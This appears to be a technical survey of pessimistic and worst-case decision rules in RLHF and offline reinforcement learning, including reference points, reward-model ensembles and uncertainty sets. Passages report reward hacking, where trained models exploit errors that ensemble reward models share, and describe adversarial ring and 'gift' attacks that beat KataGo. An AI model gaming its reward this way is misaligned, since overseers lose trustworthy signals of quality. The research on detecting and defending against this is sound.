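The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the same model before this training.

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of its predictions. Comparison data therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, however many comparisons people make. With a single reward function, this is harmless because the constant shifts every policy's score equally.

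### Three answers and two reward functions

The constant matters once an agent takes a minimum over several reward functions. In an invented example, people have compared two familiar answers, A and B, many times and preferred A in 73% of cases, but nobody has compared either with an unfamiliar answer, C. One reward function that fits the data gives A, B and C rewards of 0, −1 and 3, and another that fits equally well gives them 0, −1 and −3. The agent uses maximin over these two reward functions.

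| Answer set to zero | Rewards if C is good | Rewards if C is bad | Lowest values | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −1, 3 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, −3 | A |
| B | 1, 0, 4 | 1, 0, −2 | 1, 0, −2 | A |
| C | −3, −4, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | −3, −4, 0 | C |

The comparisons are the same in every row. A is always 1 better than B, and C is either 3 better than A or 3 worse. The choice changes because setting C to zero subtracts 3 from one reward function and adds 3 to the other, while adding the same number to both would not affect the choice.

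If an answer's reward is set to zero, its worst case is also zero, so another answer can replace it only by beating it under every reward function. A beats B under both functions, so it replaces B, but neither A nor B beats C if C is good. When rewards are measured against C, the worst case for A is that C is excellent, so being pessimistic about A means being optimistic about C.

This can happen without anyone deliberately setting C to zero, because separately trained reward models can settle at different levels. If the rewards from the model in which C is bad were all 10 higher, at (10, 9, 7), the other model would give the lowest value for every answer. The minimum would then equal that other model's rewards, and the agent would choose C, which that model rates highest.

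The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this either. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer one third of the time, the pessimistic policy gives C about 4% of the time if A is at zero and about 94% of the time if C is at zero.

Minimax regret avoids the problem because the constant cancels out of the regret calculation. The largest regrets are 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, wherever the zero is set. But this rule is less cautious, and under it an agent that can randomize picks A half the time and C half the time.

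### The reference point in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while planning routes for a simulated robot. A designer writes a reward function for maps with grass, dirt and a target, without thinking of lava. The robot treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants. Any function that would have led to equally good behavior on the training maps could be the right one, so the reward for lava could be almost anything. The robot samples a set of likely functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

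The reward of a route depends on features such as how much grass it crosses, and the zero point of each feature is typically arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a designer shifts the features so that one of two actions scores zero, the robot will take that action, even if it means driving through lava, unless the other is better under every sampled reward function. They conclude that "rewards need a reference point" and compare three.

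The worst case can be measured against the robot's initial state. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the rewards of going elsewhere are very uncertain, so a robot that started on lava would tend to stay there. The worst case can also be measured against the average features the robot would have encountered on the training maps, which makes the robot default to routes with similar features.

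The remaining option adjusts each reward function *w* for how much reward the map offers under it, by subtracting

$$\log \int \exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi$$

where ξ ranges over all possible routes and φ(ξ) lists a route's features. The best routes contribute most to this quantity, so the rule resembles minimax regret. With the three answers in place of routes, the worst cases are −3.07 for A and −3.35 for C, so A wins narrowly.

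In a preliminary test, the training average performed best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Performance improved even more when the robot took the worst case separately at each step, a form of rectangular uncertainty, instead of once for the whole route. The researchers suspect this helped because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-route version works only if one sampled function captures the worst case for every type of terrain. On simple maps, the robot reliably avoided lava, but the same worst-case reasoning would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

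### Pessimistic learning from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply pessimism to the comparisons themselves. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. After finding the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit the comparisons, they consider all weights that fit nearly as well and score a policy by the worst of these:

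$$\text{score}(\pi) = (\phi_\pi - v)^{\top}\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, *v* is the reference vector, Σ describes which differences between answers the data cover, and *f* sets the degree of pessimism. A small positive λ keeps the penalty finite.

Zhu and colleagues show why the reference *v* is needed using two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals the weight on the second feature but not on the first, which they share. Without a reference, the penalty can become arbitrarily large as λ shrinks, even though the comparisons show which answer is better. With (1, 0) as the reference, the shared feature cancels and the penalty on the other answer is at most *f*.

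They remark that subtracting a constant vector "will not change the induced policy". This is true for a fixed set of weights, but the penalty also contains *v*, so the pessimistic policy can change. This can happen in the example of A, B and C. Suppose each answer has its own feature and the data contain only comparisons of A with B. Let the estimated rewards be 0.5, −0.5 and 0, with *f* at 1 and λ at 0.01.

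| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.6 | −7.6 | −10.0 |
| A | 0 | −2.0 | −12.8 |
| C | −11.8 | −12.8 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which here means A or B. Their bound on the agent's loss holds for any reference, but it grows when the data contain less information about how the best policy differs from the reference. If A is the best answer and C is the reference, the bound is nearly useless.

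Pessimism is useful when its reference is well chosen. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which an agent that trusts the best-fitting rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic agent's loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

### Relative pessimism in ATAC

A reference can help even when the data include actual rewards. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATAC, which Li and colleagues later used to train walking robots on the wrong rewards. ATAC measures a policy against μ, the policy that collected the data. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism. Absolute pessimism instead maximizes a lower bound on the policy's own value.

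In an invented example, the data-collecting policy is worth 5 in one scenario and 1 in another, while an unfamiliar policy is worth 2 in both. Under absolute pessimism, or plain maximin, the agent compares the worst-case values, 1 and 2, and switches to the unfamiliar policy. Relative pessimism adds a preference for the data-collecting policy by using it as the baseline. Switching would lose 3 in the first scenario and gain 1 in the second, so the agent avoids the possible loss by staying.

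ATAC is a game between a policy π and a critic *f*, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The critic looks for estimates that make the policy look bad compared with the recorded actions:

$$f^{\pi} \in \arg\min_{f}\; \big[L(\pi, f) + \beta\,E(\pi, f)\big], \qquad L(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big]$$

*L* compares the critic's value for the policy's action with its value for the recorded action *a*, averaged over the recorded states. *E* measures how badly the critic's estimates fit the data. An action's value should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and *E* is the average squared difference between the two. A higher β forces the critic to fit the data more closely. The policy then maximizes $L(\pi, f^{\pi})$.

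The guarantee holds because the critic never overestimates a policy's advantage over μ. The policy's true values fit the data perfectly, so the critic can choose them without penalty, and under them *L* is proportional to the real advantage. The critic chooses either these values or ones that give the policy a lower assessment. The policy μ always has an *L* of exactly zero, so the policy with the highest assessment scores at least zero, and its real advantage is therefore at least zero too.

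This argument holds for any β of zero or more, if the policy can imitate μ and the critic can represent the true values. With a finite dataset, the policy may fall short of μ by an amount that shrinks as the data grow. When β is zero, rewards have no effect on the critic and the policy imitates μ. Absolute pessimism guarantees improvement only when β is well chosen. On one dataset for the hopper robot, ATAC outperformed the data-collecting policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism did so only within a narrow range.

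Cheng and colleagues also compared the two kinds of pessimism on standard benchmarks, choosing β for each dataset by testing the trained policies. The table gives median scores over ten runs.

| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
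| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Relocate, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the medium-expert data, absolute pessimism did worse than the policy that collected the data, and relative pessimism did much better. But on the human demonstrations of tasks for a simulated robot hand, even ATAC did far worse than the demonstrators. The theorem's assumptions may fail there, or there may be too little data for its guarantee to be useful.

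### Choosing a reference policy for language models

Absolute pessimism isn't well defined for comparison data, because comparisons don't fix the absolute level of rewards. For this reason, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, subtract the expected reward of a baseline policy before taking the worst case. In their experiments, the baseline is the answers that people preferred. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the baseline, so it would not apply if the baseline were C, which nobody has compared with anything.

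Liu and colleagues show that this baseline leads to a simple training method. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, the only data point is that a person preferred answer *a* to answer *b*. A model can fully satisfy the DPO objective by never giving *b*, however it divides the remaining probability between *a* and an unseen answer *c*. It might therefore give each half the time, even if *c* is the worst of the three. The pessimistic method adds a term that rewards imitating the baseline, and the resulting model gives *a* every time.

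*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* extends ATAC's game to comparisons of whole sequences of actions. An adversary chooses a reward function that makes the policy look bad compared with the data-collecting policy, and is penalized for departing from the reward model. The penalty depends only on differences in reward between pairs of recorded sequences, so the unknown constant also cancels in the penalty.

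A reference policy can serve as the zero point for scores or as something the new policy must stay close to. Liu and colleagues use separate policies for these two purposes, while Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a reference only as the zero point. They train a reward model to fit the comparisons while keeping the highest score any policy can get under it low relative to the reference's score. Their reference is usually a model trained to imitate the answers in the data.

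On a summarization task, Xu and colleagues generated several summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The chosen summary beat a human-written one 32.0% of the time with an ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic rewards without a KL penalty, and it performed well despite moving far from the data in KL divergence. Measuring the worst case against familiar behavior therefore doesn't necessarily keep a policy close to that behavior.

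Developers sometimes don't know the policy that produced their data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose answer probabilities outsiders cannot see. Some earlier pessimistic methods assume the reference policy generated the data, and Liu and colleagues' method needs a policy that the data cover well.

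Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, measures rewards against the recorded answers themselves. It splits the comparisons into parts, trains a DPO-style model on each part, and gives each answer the lowest of the models' implied rewards. DPO leaves an unknown constant in each model's rewards, which could decide which model is lowest. PEPO therefore shifts each model's rewards so that they average zero over recorded answers to the same prompt from the other parts of the data. In the example of A, B and C, if A and B appear equally often, this puts zero halfway between their rewards, and the pessimist chooses A.

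PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Its guarantee covers only finite sets of prompts and answers, and taking the minimum across several models cannot correct an error they all share. A prompt that isn't in the data also has no recorded answers from which to compute the average.

Even a familiar reference model can favor the answer that people rejected, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization (2026)* examines such cases. DPO measures how far the new model has improved on the reference, so it weakens its correction once the new model is less wrong than the reference, even if the new model still favors the rejected answer. The paper proposes treating the reference as neutral in these cases, which raised the trained models' win rates.

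### When the scenarios are groups of people

The scenarios so far have been competing guesses about a single reward function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also considers annotators who each have their own reward function. Ordinary training can then serve some people badly. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes two equally large groups that prefer different options. A small error in the reward model can put one option slightly ahead, and a policy that maximizes this reward will choose that option almost every time.

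Group maximin instead chooses the policy that is best for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward function of group *g*. Mathematically this is ordinary maximin with groups as scenarios, but all of the scenarios are true at once. The rule ignores the size of each group, just as maximin ignores the probability of each scenario.

It also needs a zero point for every group. In an invented example, one group prefers a familiar style of answer, F, by 2, and another prefers a style the model has rarely used, G, by 1. The model may mix the two styles.

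| Zero point | Rewards of F and G, group 1 | Rewards of F and G, group 2 | Share of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Each group's favorite | 0, −2 | −1, 0 | 1/3 |
| Each group's least favorite | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| G | 2, 0 | −1, 0 | 1 |

The model uses the unfamiliar style never, always or part of the time, depending on the zero point. More comparisons would not resolve this, because they cannot show which group is worse off to begin with. Even the size of a group's preference is hard to interpret. A difference of 1 means that 73% of choices favor G, which could reflect a mild preference that everyone shares or a strong one that some members oppose.

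### When preferences run in a circle

Sometimes no reward function fits people's choices. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Such a cycle can arise in a group even if every member's preferences are consistent. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers have found cycles in human feedback and in judgments by language models.

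The minimax winner is a policy that does as well as possible against the rival that is hardest for it to beat. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment (2024)* calls it the von Neumann winner and defines it, in simplified notation, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The worst case here is over rival policies instead of reward functions, so there is no constant to choose. Every problem of this kind has a minimax winner, and no rival beats it more than half the time. If a reward function does explain the preferences, Swamy and colleagues note, the minimax winner is simply the best policy for it.

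In the main example of a cycle, people always prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *a*, and the minimax winner gives each a third of the time. Both players in the game have the same aims and options, so the policy can play against itself. The training method generates several outputs from one policy and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. When the experimenters created cycles by combining different groups' preferences, this method found the mixture, while a method based on a reward model always settled on a single option.

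The mixture can give a large share to a poorly understood answer. In another invented example, A beats B in 90% of a great many comparisons. Only a handful of comparisons involve C, and they suggest that B beats C 60% of the time and that C beats A 60% of the time. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A leads B by 80 percentage points and the other two margins are 20 points each, so C's share of the minimax winner is two thirds, and A and B get one sixth each.

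C gets a large share because A beats B decisively, which is not evidence about C. The share also depends on the comparison between A and C, which has very little data. If further comparisons showed that A beats C even 51% of the time, the cycle would disappear and the minimax winner would always give A.

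## Gaps in the uncertainty set: when unmodelled risk looks like safety

An agent following a worst-case rule can also choose an unfamiliar option because nobody has listed what might go wrong with it. Dangers missing from the agent's scenarios don't affect its choice.

Lists of dangers tend to be longest for familiar options, because people discover most faults by using things. In an invented example, a hospital has used one infusion pump for ten years and knows twelve ways it can fail, the worst of which costs 8. The new pump has one documented fault, which costs 3, so maximin picks the new pump. If an engineer finds a thirteenth fault in the old pump, its worst case can get worse but not better. Research helps an option under maximin only when it rules scenarios out, and an option that nobody has studied keeps its clean record. (The robust monetary rules have the same limitation, since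 they guard only against the errors their designers wrote down.)

### A failure rate of zero after three trials

The gap can also come from the mathematics of the set. Suppose an agent has tried a familiar action 1,000 times, with 10 failures, and another action 3 times, with none. The observed failure rates are 1% and 0%. The agent knows that these could be wrong, so it considers every failure rate *p* that is close enough to the observed rate $\hat p$. It measures closeness by relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence:

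$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

If the agent allows a distance of up to 0.05, the highest failure rate in the familiar action's set is about 5.5%, where the two terms of the distance are 0.094 and −0.044. For the action with three trials, $\hat p$ is 0, so any *p* above zero makes the distance infinite. Its set contains only a failure rate of 0%, so maximin picks it.

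Making the agent more pessimistic only widens the margin. At a radius of 0.5, the familiar action's worst case rises to 22%, while the other action's stays at 0%.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that uncertainty sets based on relative entropy and similar measures leave out every distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability in the reference distribution. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) adds that such sets can exclude the true distribution while including "pathological" ones.

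Other measures stay finite when a distribution includes new outcomes, although, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), researchers often study restricted versions that exclude those outcomes. Swapping *p* and $\hat p$ in the formula is enough to make the value finite. Another choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls the ability to include new outcomes this distance's "crucial advantage".

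The table applies several repairs to the two actions. For the Wasserstein row, success and failure are a distance of 1 apart.

| How the agent builds the set | Worst failure rate, 10 failures in 1,000 | Worst failure rate, 0 failures in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, radius 0.05 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Relative entropy with *p* and $\hat p$ swapped, radius 0.05 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Wasserstein distance, radius 0.05 | 6% | 5% |
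| Relative entropy, radius 0.05, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| 95% upper confidence limit | 1.7% | 63% |

In the second and third rows, the untested action can fail, but the agent still prefers it. The radius is the same for both actions, so the agent treats 3 trials as being as informative as 1,000. The last two rows also fix this. The imaginary results are a simple prior, and they change an estimate based on 3 trials much more than one based on 1,000. The confidence limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce so few failures at least 5% of the time.

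None of these repairs can add an outcome that nobody has named. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a designer has to declare a support set for a Wasserstein set, and that even with a very large radius the agent guards only against scenarios in that support set. For example, if the designer has listed "works" and "fails" but not "fails and sets fire to the building", the agent won't guard against the fire at any radius.

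### Controllers that could not tolerate changes to themselves

A design method may guard against errors in the model of the machine but still assume that the controller itself is exact, although real controllers have rounding errors and imperfect components. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gave examples of controllers that were optimal or robust by the field's standard criteria, yet could make the whole system unstable after "vanishingly small perturbations" of their own coefficients. Control engineers argued about this gap after the paper appeared.

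In their first example, the controller was designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in feedback strength. It keeps the system stable until the feedback is 3.5 times as strong as intended, but a decrease of about 0.08% makes the system unstable. Moreira and Basilio (2007) explain why in *Fragility problem revisited*. Engineers can plot the system's response as a curve, which in this case has to encircle a critical point for the system to be stable. Shifting the curve to leave more room for increases leaves less room for decreases, and the design criterion did not account for decreases.

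Mäkilä (1998), in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*, made four objections: engineers already knew about the problem, the examples were poorly chosen, a different criterion would fix the problem, and so would a different implementation. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all four in their reply. Mäkilä continued the critique in *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999), which Moreira and Basilio credit with showing that the first controller had been miscalculated. The corrected controller is still fragile and becomes unstable if its coefficients change by about 0.14%.

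Moreira and Basilio also recalculated how much change the controllers could tolerate, and got higher figures in every case. The most extreme case was a magnetic suspension system, for which Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure gave a tolerance of about 10<sup>−13</sup>%. That measure divides the size of the smallest destabilizing change by the size of all the coefficients together, some of which are enormous. Almost all that change falls on one small coefficient, which would have to move by 80%. When every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the system tolerates 6.58%.

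Moreira and Basilio blame the fragility on badly chosen criteria and weights, not on robust optimization in general. When they changed the first example's criterion to cover increases, decreases and delays together, the new controller tolerated changes of 14.2% in its coefficients. It remained stable for feedback between 0.75 and 1.5 times the intended strength, so it lost much of the original protection against increases. This supports their defense of the method, but it also means the designer has to know which errors to include.

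### Reward models that make the same mistake

Developers of AI systems can't list every error a reward model might make, so they often train several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Taking the lowest of their rewards, as PEPO does, protects the agent only if at least one model doesn't share the error. Suppose three models give a familiar answer 4, 5 and 6, and all three mistakenly give a strange answer 7. The strange answer wins because its minimum is higher, and the models' agreement makes its reward look certain.

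Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often such ensembles help. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. On data like the training data, all 25 were about equally accurate. The reward models, especially those from different pretraining runs, disagreed more on the outputs of a language model trained to score well.

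Ensembles of reward models helped in one summarization test. The language model wrote several summaries, a single reward model or an ensemble picked one, and a larger reward model compared that choice with a summary from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five. Averaging the ensemble's rewards usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

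But the models in the ensembles also shared errors, which training exploited. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

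Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by 3, the scores are identical to those the judges would give if the answer really were 3 better. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error is a shared part *c* plus an independent part *u*. With *J* judges,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

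The error that all the judges share doesn't show up in their disagreement. If the shared error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1, going from 5 judges to 100 lowers the variance of the average error only from 1.2 to 1.01. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Errors in that evidence can also look like a mistake shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two independent sources of a different kind, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

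*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training, enlarging an ensemble with a shared bias brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased average. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this kind of failure. A model trained against several evaluators on school mathematics problems improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

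### Edge-of-reach states

An ensemble can also miss a danger that lies outside what it measures, even when its measurements are accurate. Like MOReL, many offline methods train the agent inside a learned model and penalize it for going where an ensemble of models disagrees. Many of these methods start simulated runs from recorded states and keep them short so that the model's errors don't build up.

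Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true rules of the environment. The agents' performance collapsed on most of the datasets, even though an exact model should have helped. An exact model leaves no disagreement to penalize (a detector like MOReL's would also find none), and the agents turned out to need the penalty for a reason other than model error.

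For example, suppose the data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, and a simulated run lasts five steps of one position each. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step of a run, so it never tries an action from there. Training uses the estimated value of position 15 to calculate the value of position 14, but never corrects that estimate. If the neural network estimates the value of position 15 as 50 when it is really 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent learns values of 45 for position 14 and 40.5 for position 13. It then heads for position 15.

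Sims and colleagues call position 15 an edge-of-reach state. In a simple simulated environment, the agent succeeded when they corrected the estimates for only these states, which made up 0.4% of the states during training. They then developed a method called RAVL, which trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. The table compares it with MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes uncertainty about the environment. A score of 100 represents expert performance.

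| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

According to Sims and colleagues, the older penalties worked by accident, because learned models tend to disagree where edge-of-reach states occur. RAVL instead applies the pessimism to the value estimates, where the error is. It still depends on disagreement among its value networks, so it would miss a state that they all overestimated in the same way.

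### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An agent could instead measure unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks one. As *N* grows, the answers are more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

Their method, called caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the language model. The predictions should be accurate for typical answers and poor for strange ones. The method therefore subtracts the squared prediction error from the reward:

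$$\text{score}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, *T* the features inside the reward model and *P* the prediction. Caution uses the error as a penalty, whereas random network distillation uses a similar error as an exploration bonus.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

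| Test | Reward only, best *N* | Reward only, *N* = 512 | Prediction error only, *N* = 512 | Both, *N* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the agent did best when it combined the reward model's score with how typical each answer was. On the other tests, it did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so unreliable that even the combined score did worse than the reward model alone had done at its best, with fewer answers.

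The penalty depends on a good measure of unfamiliarity. When the second network had to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at *N* = 512 never rose above 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

The method may also be rewarding familiar formatting rather than good reasoning. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and adding caution moved it down to 996th. That answer also left out the required format for the final result, which may be why it looked unfamiliar. A correct answer in an unusual format could get the same penalty.

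### Go positions that self-play rarely produces

Go programs look ahead at an opponent's strongest replies and use a neural network to judge the positions they reach. KataGo, a leading program, trained this network by playing against itself. Groups of stones that form a large ring apparently occur too rarely in those games for the network to learn to judge them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker that leads KataGo into forming such a ring and then captures it. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

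This can happen even if the program doesn't favor unfamiliar positions. It guards against the replies it considers, but the network scores the ring as safe, so a dangerous position is rated no worse than an ordinary one. The attacker plays badly in general, and even amateurs can beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was already in use: KataGo's developers had been starting some of its training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo for nine rounds against a repeatedly updated attacker. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network focused too much on small areas of the board. They trained new attackers against each defense.

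| Defense | Attacker | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
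| Nine rounds against an attacker | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses worked well against attacks the program had already faced. The version trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker. But new attackers found variations that a human would hardly notice, usually with far less computing power than the defense had needed. The gift attack exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. More search helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

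Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. In self-play, a program's opponent shares its blind spots, so training rarely exposes them. Tseng and colleagues did not test this directly, and a later experiment suggests self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. In games that began with a ring already on the board, the attacker beat the ordinary network 70% of the time, but beat a network that combined the ordinary design with transformer layers only 24% of the time. So the design of the network matters too, although Ju and colleagues used the existing attacker rather than training a new one against their network.

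## Conditions for caution and how to build them in

Before building a worst-case agent, a designer can test whether it will keep to its baseline, and the test is exact when the numbers of options and scenarios are finite. Neither the test nor maximin depends on how familiar an action is, so a designer who wants to limit unfamiliar actions as such also needs other tools.

### A test for keeping the baseline

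The test measures every option against the baseline *b*. The advantage of option *c* in scenario *s* is

$$d(c,s) = w(c,s) - w(b,s)$$

The baseline's own advantage is zero in every scenario. Suppose the agent can mix options in any proportions and wants the mixture with the highest worst-case advantage. The baseline is then optimal exactly when some probability distribution *p* over the scenarios satisfies

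$$\sum_s p(s)\,d(c,s) \le 0 \quad \text{for every option } c$$

In other words, there must be some way to assign probabilities to the scenarios so that no option is better than the baseline on average, even if nobody believes those probabilities.

One half of the proof is short. If such a *p* exists, every mixture also has an average advantage of zero or less. An average of positive numbers is positive, so every mixture must fail to beat the baseline in at least one scenario. Its worst-case advantage is therefore at most zero, which the baseline achieves.

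The other half uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. If *q* is the agent's mixture, the theorem gives

$$\max_q \min_s \sum_c q(c)\,d(c,s) \;=\; \min_p \max_c \sum_s p(s)\,d(c,s)$$

If the baseline is optimal, the left side is zero, so the right side is zero too. Under the *p* that achieves this minimum, every option has an average advantage of zero or less.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a two-scenario case that fails the test. The baseline is worth 2 in the first scenario and 1 in the second. One alternative is worth 3 and 1, and another is worth 2 and 2. If the first scenario has probability *p*, the alternatives beat the baseline by *p* and 1 − *p* on average, and these can't both be zero. Neither alternative guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time gains 1/2 in both scenarios.

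A mixture can beat the baseline even if each alternative is sometimes worse, as in this invented example.

| | Advantage in scenario 1 | Advantage in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Option U | 3 | −1 |
| Option V | −1 | 3 |
| Half U, half V | 1 | 1 |

U is no better than the baseline on average only if scenario 1 has a probability of at most 1/4. V is no better only if that probability is at least 3/4. No distribution meets both conditions, so the agent leaves the baseline. If the losses were 3 instead of 1, equal probabilities would meet both conditions and the agent would stay.

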